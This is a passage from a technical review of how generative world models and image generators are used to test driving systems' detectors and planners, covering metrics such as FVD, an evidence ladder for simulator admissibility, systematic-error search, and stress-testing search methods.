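A similar problem arises when the car returns to a street that has left the model's limited history, because the model then generates the street from scratch. The ZYT AI Team added a memory to address this and trained it on nearly a million pairs of drives through the same place. Real recordings rarely contain such pairs, so the team reconstructed the recorded scenes with Gaussian splatting and rendered the second drive of each pair.

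Objects can also appear from nowhere. In the right turn that Vista barely followed, Cosmos 3 suddenly generated a truck directly in front of the car, which no driving model could have anticipated. Disappearing objects are worse for a detector test, because if a pedestrian vanishes but the label remains, the detector is wrongly marked as having missed the pedestrian.

Other drivers in video world models often don't react to the tested car. Yan and colleagues made the car force its way into traffic and measured how often the neighbouring driver slowed down. The neighbour did so in 12.5% of cases in Vista and 82.0% in CausalDrive, but CausalDrive was given a text prompt asking for polite traffic, so its result shows that the prompt works, not that the traffic is realistic. The study also counts every neighbour that fails to yield as a false collision, although real drivers sometimes refuse to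 yield. The driving model UniAD scored higher in CausalDrive than in two older simulators, which Yan and colleagues treat as a sign of realism. As with DecoupleGS, the higher score could also mean that the test is too easy.

ReactDrive predicts the positions and speeds of other road users before it generates the video. In 623 comparisons with five other models, people preferred the road users' reactions in ReactDrive's videos 96.0% of the time. The predicted positions might also be useful as labels if the video follows them closely.

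### Does better-looking video follow commands better?

The usual score for generated video is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), where lower is better. It applies the FID formula to features from a network that analyses short clips, so both unnatural motion and poor images raise the score. FVD compares one set of clips with another and does not measure whether each clip shows what it was supposed to.

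*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a direct measure of how well a model follows commands. The researchers used 400 clips from nuScenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. The commands came from ACT-Bench, a benchmark for action following, which also supplies a network that estimates the car's manoeuvre and path from a video. On real clips, this network misplaced the path by 0.77 m on average and identified about 94% of manoeuvres correctly.

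| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD variant more sensitive to motion flaws (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Distance between the sets of generated and real paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres carried out | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of clips ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
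| Longest time with an average deviation of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produces better-looking video, but Epona follows commands more reliably. Both do better than chance, which is 0.125 for the manoeuvres. Epona was almost always right on curves and at constant speed, but both models did badly when told to start or stop, which is a serious weakness for safety tests because many of them depend on braking.

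Oefinger and colleagues chose the limit of 1.8 m, half the width of an American lane, so that the car would stay in its lane. But the limit applies to the average deviation over the whole period. If the error grows steadily from zero, the deviation at the end is about twice the average, or up to a full lane width, though some of it may lie along the road rather than across it. Even 3.2 s is short for a crash test, since the collision in the NeuroNCAP scenarios of the previous section comes after about four seconds.

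The comparison has other limits. The FVD gap is only about 5%, and the two models differ in architecture, training data and size. Oefinger and colleagues also took the Vista clips from ACT-Bench but generated the Epona clips themselves.

Other studies support the general point but not the ranking. In the nuPlan tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, Epona had both the better FVD and the smaller deviation from the requested path. In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of the table. Epona had the better FVD (599 against 772), but Vista stayed closer to the true path, with an average error of 4.2 m against 5.8 m. They had trained both models further on their own simulated videos, which may explain the change. Testers can't rely on FVD to choose a world model, and probably can't rely on a published ranking for action following either. They have to measure action following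 on the model version and the kind of scene that the test will use.

### The admissibility ladder

A conventional simulator consists of parts that engineers can check separately against physics or recorded data. A world model instead learns its behaviour from video, mostly of people driving normally. The video shows what follows the actions those drivers chose, but the system under test may choose others, for which the model has to extrapolate. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. They consider it less serious for reconstructions, whose images a tester can partly compare with the source recording.

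They propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones below it:

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video is coherent and stable. This supports no claim about test results. |
| L1, action-robust | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos. |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match real behaviour within stated conditions and a stated time span, and the simulator detects and refuses inputs outside them. |
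| L3, failure-attributable | A procedure separates failures caused by the simulator from failures of the system under test. |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, results in the simulator correlate with results in reality. |

Vista and Epona both reach L1. The times of 1.6 s and 3.2 s cover only one part of L2, because the study didn't check either model against real vehicle physics or test whether it could refuse unfamiliar inputs. No general method for refusing such inputs exists yet, and L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce. Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as a first proposal and have not yet established that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* also concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical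 use.

The ladder suits tests of planning better than tests of perception. It first requires image quality that any working generator can achieve, and then mostly measures whether the world responds correctly to actions. But a detector is tested on the images themselves, and a model could respond correctly to every action and still draw pedestrians that no detector would recognise.

### Checking the physics

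VehDyn provides one of the checks that L2 requires. Wang, Du and colleagues combined images from the CARLA simulator with CarSim, which calculates tyre forces, suspension and weight transfer. They recorded all 10,080 combinations of five vehicles, four levels of road friction, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 scenes and three positions of the sun. They then trained 11 video models further on these recordings, tested a twelfth without further training, and estimated the vehicle's motion from each generated video.

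One measure uses the limit that friction sets on acceleration:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}\le\mu g$$

Here aₓ and a_y are the accelerations along and across the car, μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². On a wet road with μ = 0.5, a car can't brake harder than 4.9 m/s², so a video in which it brakes at 8 m/s² shows an impossible stop. The original simulator videos stayed within the limit in only 90.0% of frames because the motion estimate isn't perfect. Cosmos 3 Nano stayed within it in 59.1%, Vista in 53.3% and Epona in 39.4%.

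The DrivingWorld model had the best overall score for vehicle motion but ranked ninth of twelve for visual quality. Across the models, visual scores were only weakly related to realistic motion. The videos show the car from outside, so the results may not carry over exactly to a windscreen camera.

If a video world model makes the stopping distance too short, a planner can pass a test in which it should have crashed. The same error matters less when testing a detector, provided the labels match the images. Vehicle motion still affects the detector's images in some ways, for instance when hard braking tips the camera forward and shifts every object in view.

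### Running a detector on generated video

A more direct test of perception is to run the same detector on real and generated video of the same scene. The ZYT AI Team did this with YOLO, a widely used detector, on 249 scenes filmed by seven cameras. The world model received the start of each recording, the car's path and the layout, and generated the next 7.2 seconds. The team then measured how closely YOLO's detections on the two versions agreed, using the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, R is recall and a score of 1 would mean complete agreement.

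| Version of the model | FID | FVD | Detector F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 40 steps | 11.64 | 116.58 | 0.712 |
| Fast, 4 steps | 10.52 | 118.22 | 0.567 |
| Fast, 2 steps | 9.97 | 102.50 | 0.574 |
| Fast, 1 step | 11.83 | 123.28 | 0.581 |

The two-step version scores better than the slow one on both FID and FVD, but its detector agreement is about a fifth lower. A tester who chose by the usual image scores would therefore get a worse environment for testing detectors. Only the fast versions can run in a closed loop, so the slow version's published score is weak evidence of how well a closed-loop test would work.

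Even a score of 0.712 leaves much disagreement, but not all of it comes from artefacts. If the world model places a parked car slightly further along the road, the two detections no longer match, although the generated image may be plausible. The score doesn't distinguish such harmless differences from pedestrians that have become unrecognisable.

Cui and colleagues instead used known labels, generating video for the nuScenes validation scenes from the dataset's own boxes and maps. They then ran a 3D detector on it. Its mAP was 35.54 on the real images and 22.30 on the generated ones, a loss of 37% before any search for difficult conditions. Lower resolution may explain some of the loss, since the generated images were 704 by 1280 pixels and the originals 900 by 1600. Road segmentation fell much less, from 73.66 to 70.32 mIoU, as one would expect if the model reproduces large surfaces well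 and small objects poorly.

Small text is harder still. *ZYT-World* tested compression separately by encoding and decoding real video without generating anything new. A text reader run on the result scored 0.47 for agreement with the original characters, where 1 means identical, and 0.33 with the faster decoder. Compression alone would therefore spoil many tests of reading road signs.

### What a perception test needs

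A planning test requires traffic that moves and reacts plausibly, correct physics, a tested car that goes where it steers, and enough time for a decision to have consequences. It can still work if a car changes colour or a sign is unreadable. A perception test doesn't require most of this, because a detector can fail on a single frame, but the tester must know what is in that frame and exactly where.

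Layout boxes are the obvious source of that knowledge, but they aren't fully reliable. ZYT-World's training boxes come from the perception software in the recording cars, which misses some objects and reports others that aren't there. A model trained on such data may learn that a box doesn't always contain a car. A second detector could check each image, as Wang, Wang and colleagues do when they estimate collisions from detected vehicles. That is reasonable for comparing planners, but a detector test would miss any weakness the two detectors share.

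The generated video also has to match the cameras of the system being tested. Fisheye lenses distort people near the edge of the image, and the ZYT AI Team warns that differences in projection, resolution or calibration can cause perception errors in a driving model. Vista and Epona generate only a front view, so neither can test a system that combines several cameras.

On present evidence, the most defensible way to use a world model in perception testing is to generate short clips from real frames, with the layout fixed in advance and a person or an independent method checking the boxes. Short clips avoid most of the drift and don't require other drivers to react. They also let testers use the slower versions of the model, whose images agree better with real video. A long closed-loop drive can still turn up situations worth examining, but if the detector misses a pedestrian 20 seconds into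 one, that is weak evidence against the detector.

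## Which generator settings can be named, set and searched?

TACTIC's style vectors let an engineer reproduce a failure but don't identify its cause. A finding such as "the detector misses a car that is 60% hidden, seen from the side, at dusk" is much more useful because the engineer can check it by parking two cars at dusk and photographing them. The engineer can also make the system slow down near parked cars in poor light, or record the failure in the hazard log, the list of known dangers a safety team must address.

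Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, call this kind of failure a systematic error. It is a group of images that people can describe in words and on which the model often fails. They rank such groups by

$$R(z)=R_f(z)-R_B(z)$$

Here z is the description, R_f(z) is the model's average loss on images that match it, and R_B(z) is the loss that even a perfect model would have because some images are ambiguous. Nobody can compute R_B(z), so Metzen and colleagues choose groups of images in which the right answer should be clear and assume R_B(z) is zero. That assumption is reasonable for a car that is 60% hidden, but not for one that is 98% hidden.

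*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a graphics-based forerunner of these searches. The user supplies 3D models of objects, chooses controls such as rotation, zoom and background, and picks a search policy that decides which combinations to render. A dashboard then groups the failures by control. The classifier ResNet-18 generally recognised an orange at double zoom but failed when the background was one particular sunlit mountain landscape. A tester who varied only the zoom or only the background could have missed this failure.

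In 3DB, changing the zoom can't alter an object's texture, because the software computes the image from separate settings. The weakness is again realism. On a plain white background, ResNet-18 recognised the 3D model of a mug in 13% of renderings, compared with 42% of real mug photos. It recognised the lemon in 100% of renderings and 76% of real photos.

### Disentanglement and leakage

A control is disentangled if changing it leaves the other factors unchanged. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) adds a requirement called completeness, which means that each attribute has only one control. Without completeness, a tester could set the time to noon and still get a dark street because another setting also affects the light.

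Generators don't reliably learn such controls on their own. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning them from unlabelled data is impossible without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Someone has to supply labels, examples or geometry, and then measure how much each control still affects what the others are meant to set.

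One measure comes from He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*. A program changes one attribute in many images, and classifiers score every attribute before and after. The editing precision ratio is the average change in the intended attribute divided by the average change in the others:

$$EPR=\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{non-target}}}$$

The next table applies it to the pedestrian example with made-up numbers. Each row is for a change to one setting. Each cell gives the average size of the resulting change in one property, in standard deviations of that property across ordinary road photos.

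| Setting changed | Rain | Darkness | Coat colour | Camera position | People on the pavement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Time of day | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Coat colour | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Camera offset | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 20 |

Asking for rain also darkened the sky and emptied the pavement. If the detector then misses the pedestrian, the darkness may be the cause. Rain still gets a good ratio of 4 because the ratio averages the large leak with properties that hardly changed. Adding more unaffected properties to the table would raise the ratio without improving any image, so a tester should also look at the largest leak in each row. A tester can also darken the scene by 1.2 without adding rain. If the detector still misses the pedestrian, the rain wasn't necessary for the failure.

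A leak can leave the image realistic. Real rain usually comes with dark clouds and fewer people on foot, and a generator learns this from its training photos. The resulting image can be a fair test of rainy weather as a whole but poor evidence about the effect of rain alone.

He and colleagues edited generated faces and measured the ratio of the change in the intended attribute to the average change in the other attributes. The best of six editing methods scored 4.5 for adding a smile but only 1.1 for enlarging the nose, so the other attributes changed on average almost as much as the nose did.

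### How precise is each kind of control?

The oldest kind of setting is a direction in a GAN's latent space. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) generated 500,000 faces and scored them with a classifier. For each attribute, it then fitted a plane that separates the latent vectors of the highest-scoring faces from those of the lowest-scoring ones. To edit an attribute, a tester moves a latent vector z perpendicular to that plane, along the direction n, to get z + αn. The tester can set α to any value, but α doesn't measure a physical quantity, such as the percentage of a car that is hidden.

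Moving along one of these directions can also change other attributes a lot. In one GAN, moving towards "eyeglasses" raised the eyeglasses score by an average of 0.24, the score for looking male by 0.37 and the age score by 0.19. Older men in the training photos were more likely to wear glasses. The ratio from He and colleagues, calculated from these averages, would be about 1.7 even though the score for looking male rose more than the eyeglasses score, because pose and smile barely changed.

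Shen and colleagues reduce the leak by subtracting the unwanted part of the direction. If n₁ is the direction for glasses and n₂ the one for gender, the corrected direction is n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂. This helps only with attributes that the tester has thought of and has a classifier for.

Wu and colleagues found cleaner controls deeper inside the GAN StyleGAN2, among about 9,000 numbers that each adjust one channel of the network. On faces, these numbers scored 0.75 for disentanglement and 0.87 for completeness, where 1 is perfect. The latent space that most editing methods used scored 0.54 and 0.57. In a model trained on cars, 913 channels affected only one region of the image, and about 60% of those changed windows or wheels. Distance, lighting and occlusion (how much of an object is hidden behind another) are more useful settings for a road test than wheel design.

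Text is the easiest control to name, but it is imprecise. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that text-guided models ignore continuous attributes, which rules out fine-grained edits. Its examples are faces and brain scans, but a prompt for a "60% hidden" car would probably have the same problem. Text is also a poor way to set an object's position, which can strongly affect detection. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) painted objects onto roads at random places and found that detectors consistently overlooked them in certain regions of the image, even when the kind of object stayed the same.

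Boxes and masks set an object's position in pixels. But two overlapping boxes don't specify which object is in front (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so the generator may merge the objects, leave one out or give one the other's colour. *OccluRank*, the same paper, adds a rank to each box, with 1 for the object nearest the front. The ranks fix the order but not the amount of occlusion. Because objects don't fill their boxes, a van whose box covers 60% of a car's box may hide more or less than 60% of the car. Masks follow the object's outline, but a generator can still paint beyond them.

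Depth maps and poses add the third dimension. An ordinary depth map records only the nearest surface at each pixel, so it omits anything hidden behind that surface. *SeeThrough3D* (Parihar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) instead represents every object as a translucent 3D box, with a different colour on each face to show which way the object points. It renders the boxes from the chosen camera position and gives the result to the generator. The tester can therefore set distance, orientation and viewpoint as numbers. How much of an object is hidden still depends on the shape that the generator draws inside each box, so the tester has to measure it afterwards.

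A tester can set the path of another car or a pedestrian exactly in some generators and only approximately in others. In a reconstructed drive, the tester sets the position in metres for every frame, but the object's appearance can be wrong, for example when a car keeps its sunlit highlights in the shade. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, rejected radiance fields and Gaussian splats for their own tests because these methods store geometry, lighting and texture together. Video world models follow a requested path less exactly, and both Vista and Epona strayed from it by metres on average.

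### Searching combinations of attributes

Named attributes can still combine into far more cases than anyone can test. Metzen and colleagues' tool PromptAttack uses combinatorial testing to reduce the number. In one experiment, they described a minivan by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. They generated 16 images for each with Stable Diffusion, which made about 20,000 images instead of 300,000.

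In the pedestrian example, with four settings and ten values for each, 1,000 images can cover every three-way combination. They would include a dark coat at dusk in moderate rain, but with only one of the ten camera offsets. Covering every two-way combination takes 100 images, but these could miss the dark coat at dusk in moderate rain.

The minivan search found a group that people would have been unlikely to guess. Of 1,000 images of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, a vision transformer classified 300 as snowplows. It did not make this mistake consistently when any one of those attributes was changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the model confused the two because snowplows are often orange and photographed in snow, and a rear view doesn't show whether there is a plow on the front.

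The classifier VGG16 made the same mistake on 25% of the images and ConvNeXt-B on only 1%, so most of the images probably did show minivans. Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photos that fitted the description. VGG16 misclassified eight as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B six. The weakness is therefore real, but the generated images badly understated it for ConvNeXt-B, unless the 16 photos were unusually difficult.

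#### Did the generator draw what the prompt requested?

Metzen and colleagues tested whether generated images matched the request, using 100 combinations of car colour, car type and background. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified about 89% of the images as showing the requested combination, and no combination fell below 85%. At that rate, roughly two of the 16 images in a group would be wrong. PromptAttack ranks groups by the median over the 16, so two wrong images have little effect. But if most images in a group are wrong, the search produces a spurious failure, and Metzen and colleagues know of no reliable way to detect this without a person or another source of correct labels.

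Naming the attributes in the prompt also makes rare combinations appear far more often. When the prompt was only "An image of a car", the rarest combinations made up less than one in 10,000 images. With the attributes named, each of the 100 combinations made up at least one in 200.

How closely the generator followed the prompt mattered more than image quality. With only five denoising steps, the images were clearly worse, but the search was still good at finding errors that the researchers had planted in a classifier. An older version of Stable Diffusion also did better than two newer ones, apparently because it followed the prompts more closely.

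Panev and colleagues label each generated image by what it shows rather than by its prompt. After Google's Imagen 3 generates an aerial scene, a second model records the scene type, season and weather that actually appear. An editing step then adds images with attributes that turned out to be rare. They generated 5,453 images this way and ran three vehicle detectors on them, each trained separately on three datasets. All nine resulting detectors did worse than their own average in urban scenes, and seven did so in industrial ones.

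Adding real photos from the weak scene types to the training data raised average precision by up to 13 percentage points. But that gain was measured on the generated images, so it doesn't show how much the detectors improved on real ones.

Recording attributes afterwards also helps with properties that are hard to request. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes detected objects by pose, lighting and visibility to find groups with many errors. Its visibility bands run from 100% down to less than 20%, so an engineer could report a failure as "cars about 30% visible" even if the generator has no visibility setting.

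### BEV2EGO: from a road map to a camera image

Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can't easily describe a geometric layout. Two of them later helped to develop BEV2EGO, which starts from a map of the road instead. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The program places cars on a crossroads seen from above and chooses their type, colour, size and direction.
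2. It projects the layout into the camera's view. With focal length f, a point that is X to the side and Z ahead appears at a horizontal position of fX/Z.
3. It calculates the angle from which the camera sees each car. Two cars that point the same way show different sides if one is straight ahead and the other is off to the right.
4. It takes pictures of the cars from those angles, made by other generative models, and scales them by distance.
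5. An outpainting model, which fills in everything around a given part of an image, paints the scene around the cars. A road mask and a text prompt such as "cars are driving in a forest" guide it.

The program has each car's outline before one covers the other, so a tester can calculate how much of the covered car is hidden. The angle is also a number. Time of day isn't among the settings, so "at dusk" would have to go in the prompt.

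The geometry is exact only if the last step, outpainting, doesn't alter the cars' outlines. Boreiko and colleagues compared four outpainting models on 120 scenes. A standard inpainting model often made the cars bigger, which changes both the true bounding box and the share of the car that is hidden. ControlNet alone kept to the road but altered the cars' colours, and a third model sometimes drew cars driving on trees or the sea. They chose a combination of ControlNet and inpainting, which preserved the outlines best and most often showed the requested road and cars.

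#### Separating systematic errors from chance

Boreiko and colleagues generated 1,200 random scenes with two cars close together. For each scene they made nine images from different random seeds, so that the layout stayed the same while details nobody controls varied. They scored each scene by the Mean Median Score (MMS):

$$MMS=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\operatorname*{median}_{s=1,\dots,9} c_{s,t}\Big)$$

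Here c_{s,t} is the detector's highest confidence in "car" among the boxes that reach IoU threshold t in image s, and T is the number of thresholds. A higher score means worse detection. If the confidence is 0.9 in seven of the nine images and 0.1 in two, the median is 0.9 and the score is 0.1. If it is 0.1 in five images, the score rises to 0.9. A chance artefact in one or two images therefore has little effect. But an artefact that recurs in most of the nine still counts as a systematic error, and a badly drawn car could recur because the outpainting model is supposed to preserve the car's pixels.

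The table compares MMS, as a percentage at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with average precision on COCO photos.

| Detector | Average precision (higher is better) | MMS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 |

YOLOv5x6 has the best average precision but does much worse than Faster R-CNN on MMS. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a sign that good average performance can hide weak subgroups. The gap could also arise because MMS depends directly on confidence values, while average precision depends only on their order. A detector that gives correct boxes a confidence of 0.6 gets a worse MMS than one that gives them 0.95, even if both find every car. MMS also doesn't penalise false detections. It is safer to use MMS to compare one detector's results across scenes than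 to compare different detectors.

Sports cars were the hardest type for four of the five detectors. Across a larger set of ten detectors, the average score was 39.8 for black sports cars and 18.0 for blue sedans. These groups are still coarse. Five car types, 11 colours and six backgrounds make 330 combinations for a single car, before its position or angle varies, so 1,200 scenes sample them thinly.

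#### A little more occlusion

In one pair of images, a red sports car partly hides a blue car in a forest. YOLOv5n's confidence for the blue car drops from 32% to 0% when the red car hides slightly more of it. At the threshold of 0.5 from the pedestrian example, the detector would have missed the blue car in both images, so this pair only shows the loss of an already weak detection. The larger YOLOv5x6 did not fail on this scene.

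In a scene with a lake, Faster R-CNN misclassified a black sports car behind a green SUV as a boat. The error disappeared when the car was less hidden or had a different colour. The named settings make such follow-up tests easy, and the tests give the engineer a much better description of the failure than the original image does.

#### What the correlation of 0.91 measures

To check the results against reality, Boreiko and colleagues cut cars out of real photos and slid one over another, making 600 images on six backgrounds. They compared how occlusion affected MMS in these images and in generated side views. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.91 across degrees of occlusion for the five detectors in the table. For all ten detectors, it was 0.66.

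With only five detectors, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the coefficient to 0.9, so the result means that testing on the generated images ranks a handful of detectors in nearly the right order. The "real" images are also collages, without the shadows and reflections that one parked car casts on another. They test one named factor, occlusion from the side, and don't cover the combinations of colour, angle and background that BEV2EGO was built to find. To log the boat error as a hazard, an engineer would still need photos of a real black sports car behind a real green SUV.

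## How does the search choose the next image to generate?

A search uses earlier results to decide which image to generate next. It needs a score that ranks the images tried so far and a rule for picking new parameters. Boreiko and colleagues instead placed the cars in their 1,200 scenes at random, so the result for one scene did not influence the next.

### The score

The safety margin ρ can serve as the score by itself, but the search then favours the worst failure, however far-fetched the conditions. Testers can correct this with a penalty for improbable parameters:

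$$J(\theta)=\rho\big(f(G(x,\theta))\big)-\lambda\log p(\theta)$$

Here p(θ) is the probability of the conditions, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the search minimizes J. The weight is hard to choose because the search still returns the far-fetched failure if λ is too low, and may return an ordinary scene in which the detector passes if λ is too high.

Adaptive stress testing avoids this problem. Its reward function, set out by Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, includes a large penalty α for any run that ends without a failure. An optional term β rewards near misses, which helps the search early on. For a single image, the rule amounts to this cost:

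$$J_{AST}(\theta)=-\log p(\theta)+\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \rho<0\\ \alpha+\beta\rho & \text{if } \rho\ge 0\end{cases}$$

The table applies both formulas to the pedestrian example, with made-up probabilities, natural logarithms, α = 100 and β = 10.

| Conditions | Margin ρ | Probability | J with λ = 0.05 | J with λ = 0.2 | Stress-testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, dry, light coat | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | **0.98** | 105.9 |
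| Dusk, moderate rain, dark coat | −0.08 | 0.003 | **0.21** | 1.08 | **5.8** |
| Midnight, cloudburst, dark coat, camera far to one side | **−0.45** | 0.0000001 | 0.36 | 2.77 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the midnight cloudburst scores highest. With λ = 0.05, the dark coat at dusk scores highest, and with λ = 0.2, the dry evening does, even though it isn't a failure. The stress-testing rule ranks every failure above every pass and puts the most probable failure first.

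Koren and colleagues value the most likely failure partly because its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. The total probability of failure can still be higher, because many rarer failures can add up to a larger risk.

Adaptive stress testing normally works on sequences, in which a reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance at every time step. In a crosswalk example from Koren and colleagues, the program controls a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) disturbs the camera images instead.

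For rain, p(θ) can come from weather records. A latent vector z usually has a standard normal distribution, which makes the penalty ½‖z‖² plus a constant. This penalty measures how typical the vector is for the generator, which may differ from how common the scene is on the road. Neither probability measures how well the generator draws the scene. For example, a generator may render dark coats at dusk badly even though they are common.

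### Search without gradients

Random sampling is the simplest rule. The images don't depend on each other, so many computers can generate them at once, and the share of failures estimates the failure rate for that set of conditions. If 1% of images cause a failure, about 300 images give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A grid covers the settings evenly, but it would need 10,000 images for just the four settings in the pedestrian example.

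Evolutionary search keeps a population of parameter sets and improves it in rounds:

1. The program generates an image for each set and scores it.
2. It keeps the sets with the best scores.
3. It combines pairs of these, for example by taking the rain and the hour from one and the coat and the camera position from the other.
4. It changes a few values at random and starts the next round.

This method needs only a score for each image, so it works even if the tester has no access to the detector's internals, but it often takes hundreds or thousands of images.

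Bayesian optimisation uses fewer images and more calculation. After each test, it updates a cheap statistical model that predicts the margin for untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule then picks the settings with the highest expected improvement:

$$EI(\theta)=E\big[\max(0,\;\rho_{best}-\rho(\theta))\big]$$

Suppose the lowest margin so far is 0.06. The model predicts 0.10 for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.15 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected improvements are about 0.0002 and 0.025. The search tries the second candidate, although its predicted margin is worse, because it has a much better chance of being a failure.

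The usual statistical model is a Gaussian process, and the computation needed to fit it grows with the cube of the number of results. According to *AutoODD* (2025), it also tends to find many equally promising directions when there are many parameters. Bayesian optimisation therefore suits a handful of named settings better than a latent vector with thousands of entries.

In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on a classifier that decides whether an image shows a dog. They combined weather, location, time of day, fur colour and viewpoint into 1,032 descriptions and generated 50 usable images for each. This took about 200 hours on one graphics card, or 12 minutes per description. Because they had stored all the results, they could replay each search and see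 how soon it reached the 103 descriptions on which the classifier was least accurate.

Combinatorial testing, the method PromptAttack uses, did little better than random choice. Evolutionary search did much better, and Bayesian search did best. It found all 103 after testing 30% to 40% of the descriptions, which would save at least 120 of the 200 hours.

The comparison is a little unfair to combinatorial testing, which aims to cover all small combinations of attributes rather than focus on the hardest ones. The Bayesian search also used a linear statistical model, which adds up a separate effect for each attribute value. This worked well for dogs, but such a model can't represent a failure that appears only when several attributes coincide, such as the orange minivan that looked like a snowplow in front of a snowy forest. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a description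 that is hard for different reasons from the rest.

### Gradients through the generator

If the tester has full access to both the generator and the detector, calculus can replace much of the trial and error. The chain rule gives the effect of each parameter on the margin:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial G}\cdot\frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta}$$

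The program then changes all the parameters at once in the direction that lowers the margin fastest.

HyNeA, the tool developed by Weissl and colleagues, does this with a diffusion model. Instead of changing the prompt or the starting noise, it trains an auxiliary network separately for each test:

1. The diffusion model generates a street scene from random noise, a prompt and a segmentation map. The program checks that the detector finds an object of the chosen class.
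2. The program copies part of the diffusion model to create the auxiliary network. The connections between the two start at zero, so at first the image doesn't change.
3. The diffusion model generates the scene again with the auxiliary network attached, and the detector processes the result.
4. The program calculates a loss, passes its gradient back through all the denoising steps and adjusts the auxiliary network.
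5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the detector gives the wrong answer that the tester chose.

For a detector, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\lVert X'-X\rVert_F+\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}CE(\hat y_d,t)$$

The first term measures the pixel differences between the new image X′ and the first image X. The second term is low when the detector assigns the chosen wrong class t to its D = 5 most confident detections. No term measures probability, so the search penalizes plausible and implausible changes equally if they alter the pixels by the same amount.

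Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two tools that use evolutionary search. GIFTbench perturbs the latent representation of a diffusion model, adding random noise to it and recombining the results. Mimicry mixes two latent vectors of a GAN:

$$w'=(1-m)\,w_a+m\,w_b$$

Here w_a produces an image of the original class, w_b produces an image of the class the classifier is most likely to confuse with the original, and the search adjusts the mixing weights m. The table shows results for a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and for the detector YOLOv8 on street scenes. Mimicry had no suitable generator for street scenes.

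| Task | Tool | Model outputs changed | Model runs per test | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | HyNeA | 100% | 17 | 64 |
| ImageNet classes | GIFTbench | 100% | 318 | 213 |
| ImageNet classes | Mimicry | 90% | 2,529 | 121 |
| Street scenes | HyNeA | 100% | 6 | 113 |
| Street scenes | GIFTbench | 72% | 232 | 175 |

On street scenes, HyNeA needed 97% fewer detector runs than GIFTbench but took only 35% less time, because passing gradients back through a diffusion model is slow.

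The 100% is harder to interpret because it is based on comparing the detector's answers before and after the change, so a car that has vanished from the picture also counts as a success. In a survey on ImageNet classes, 20 people judged that the original object was still present in 79% of HyNeA's images, 46% of GIFTbench's and 29% of Mimicry's, so about a fifth of HyNeA's failures there may be spurious. Mimicry's low figure is unsurprising, since a mixture of a hen and a cock may not clearly be either. The survey did not cover the street scenes, which matter most for driving.

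### Counterfactual guidance

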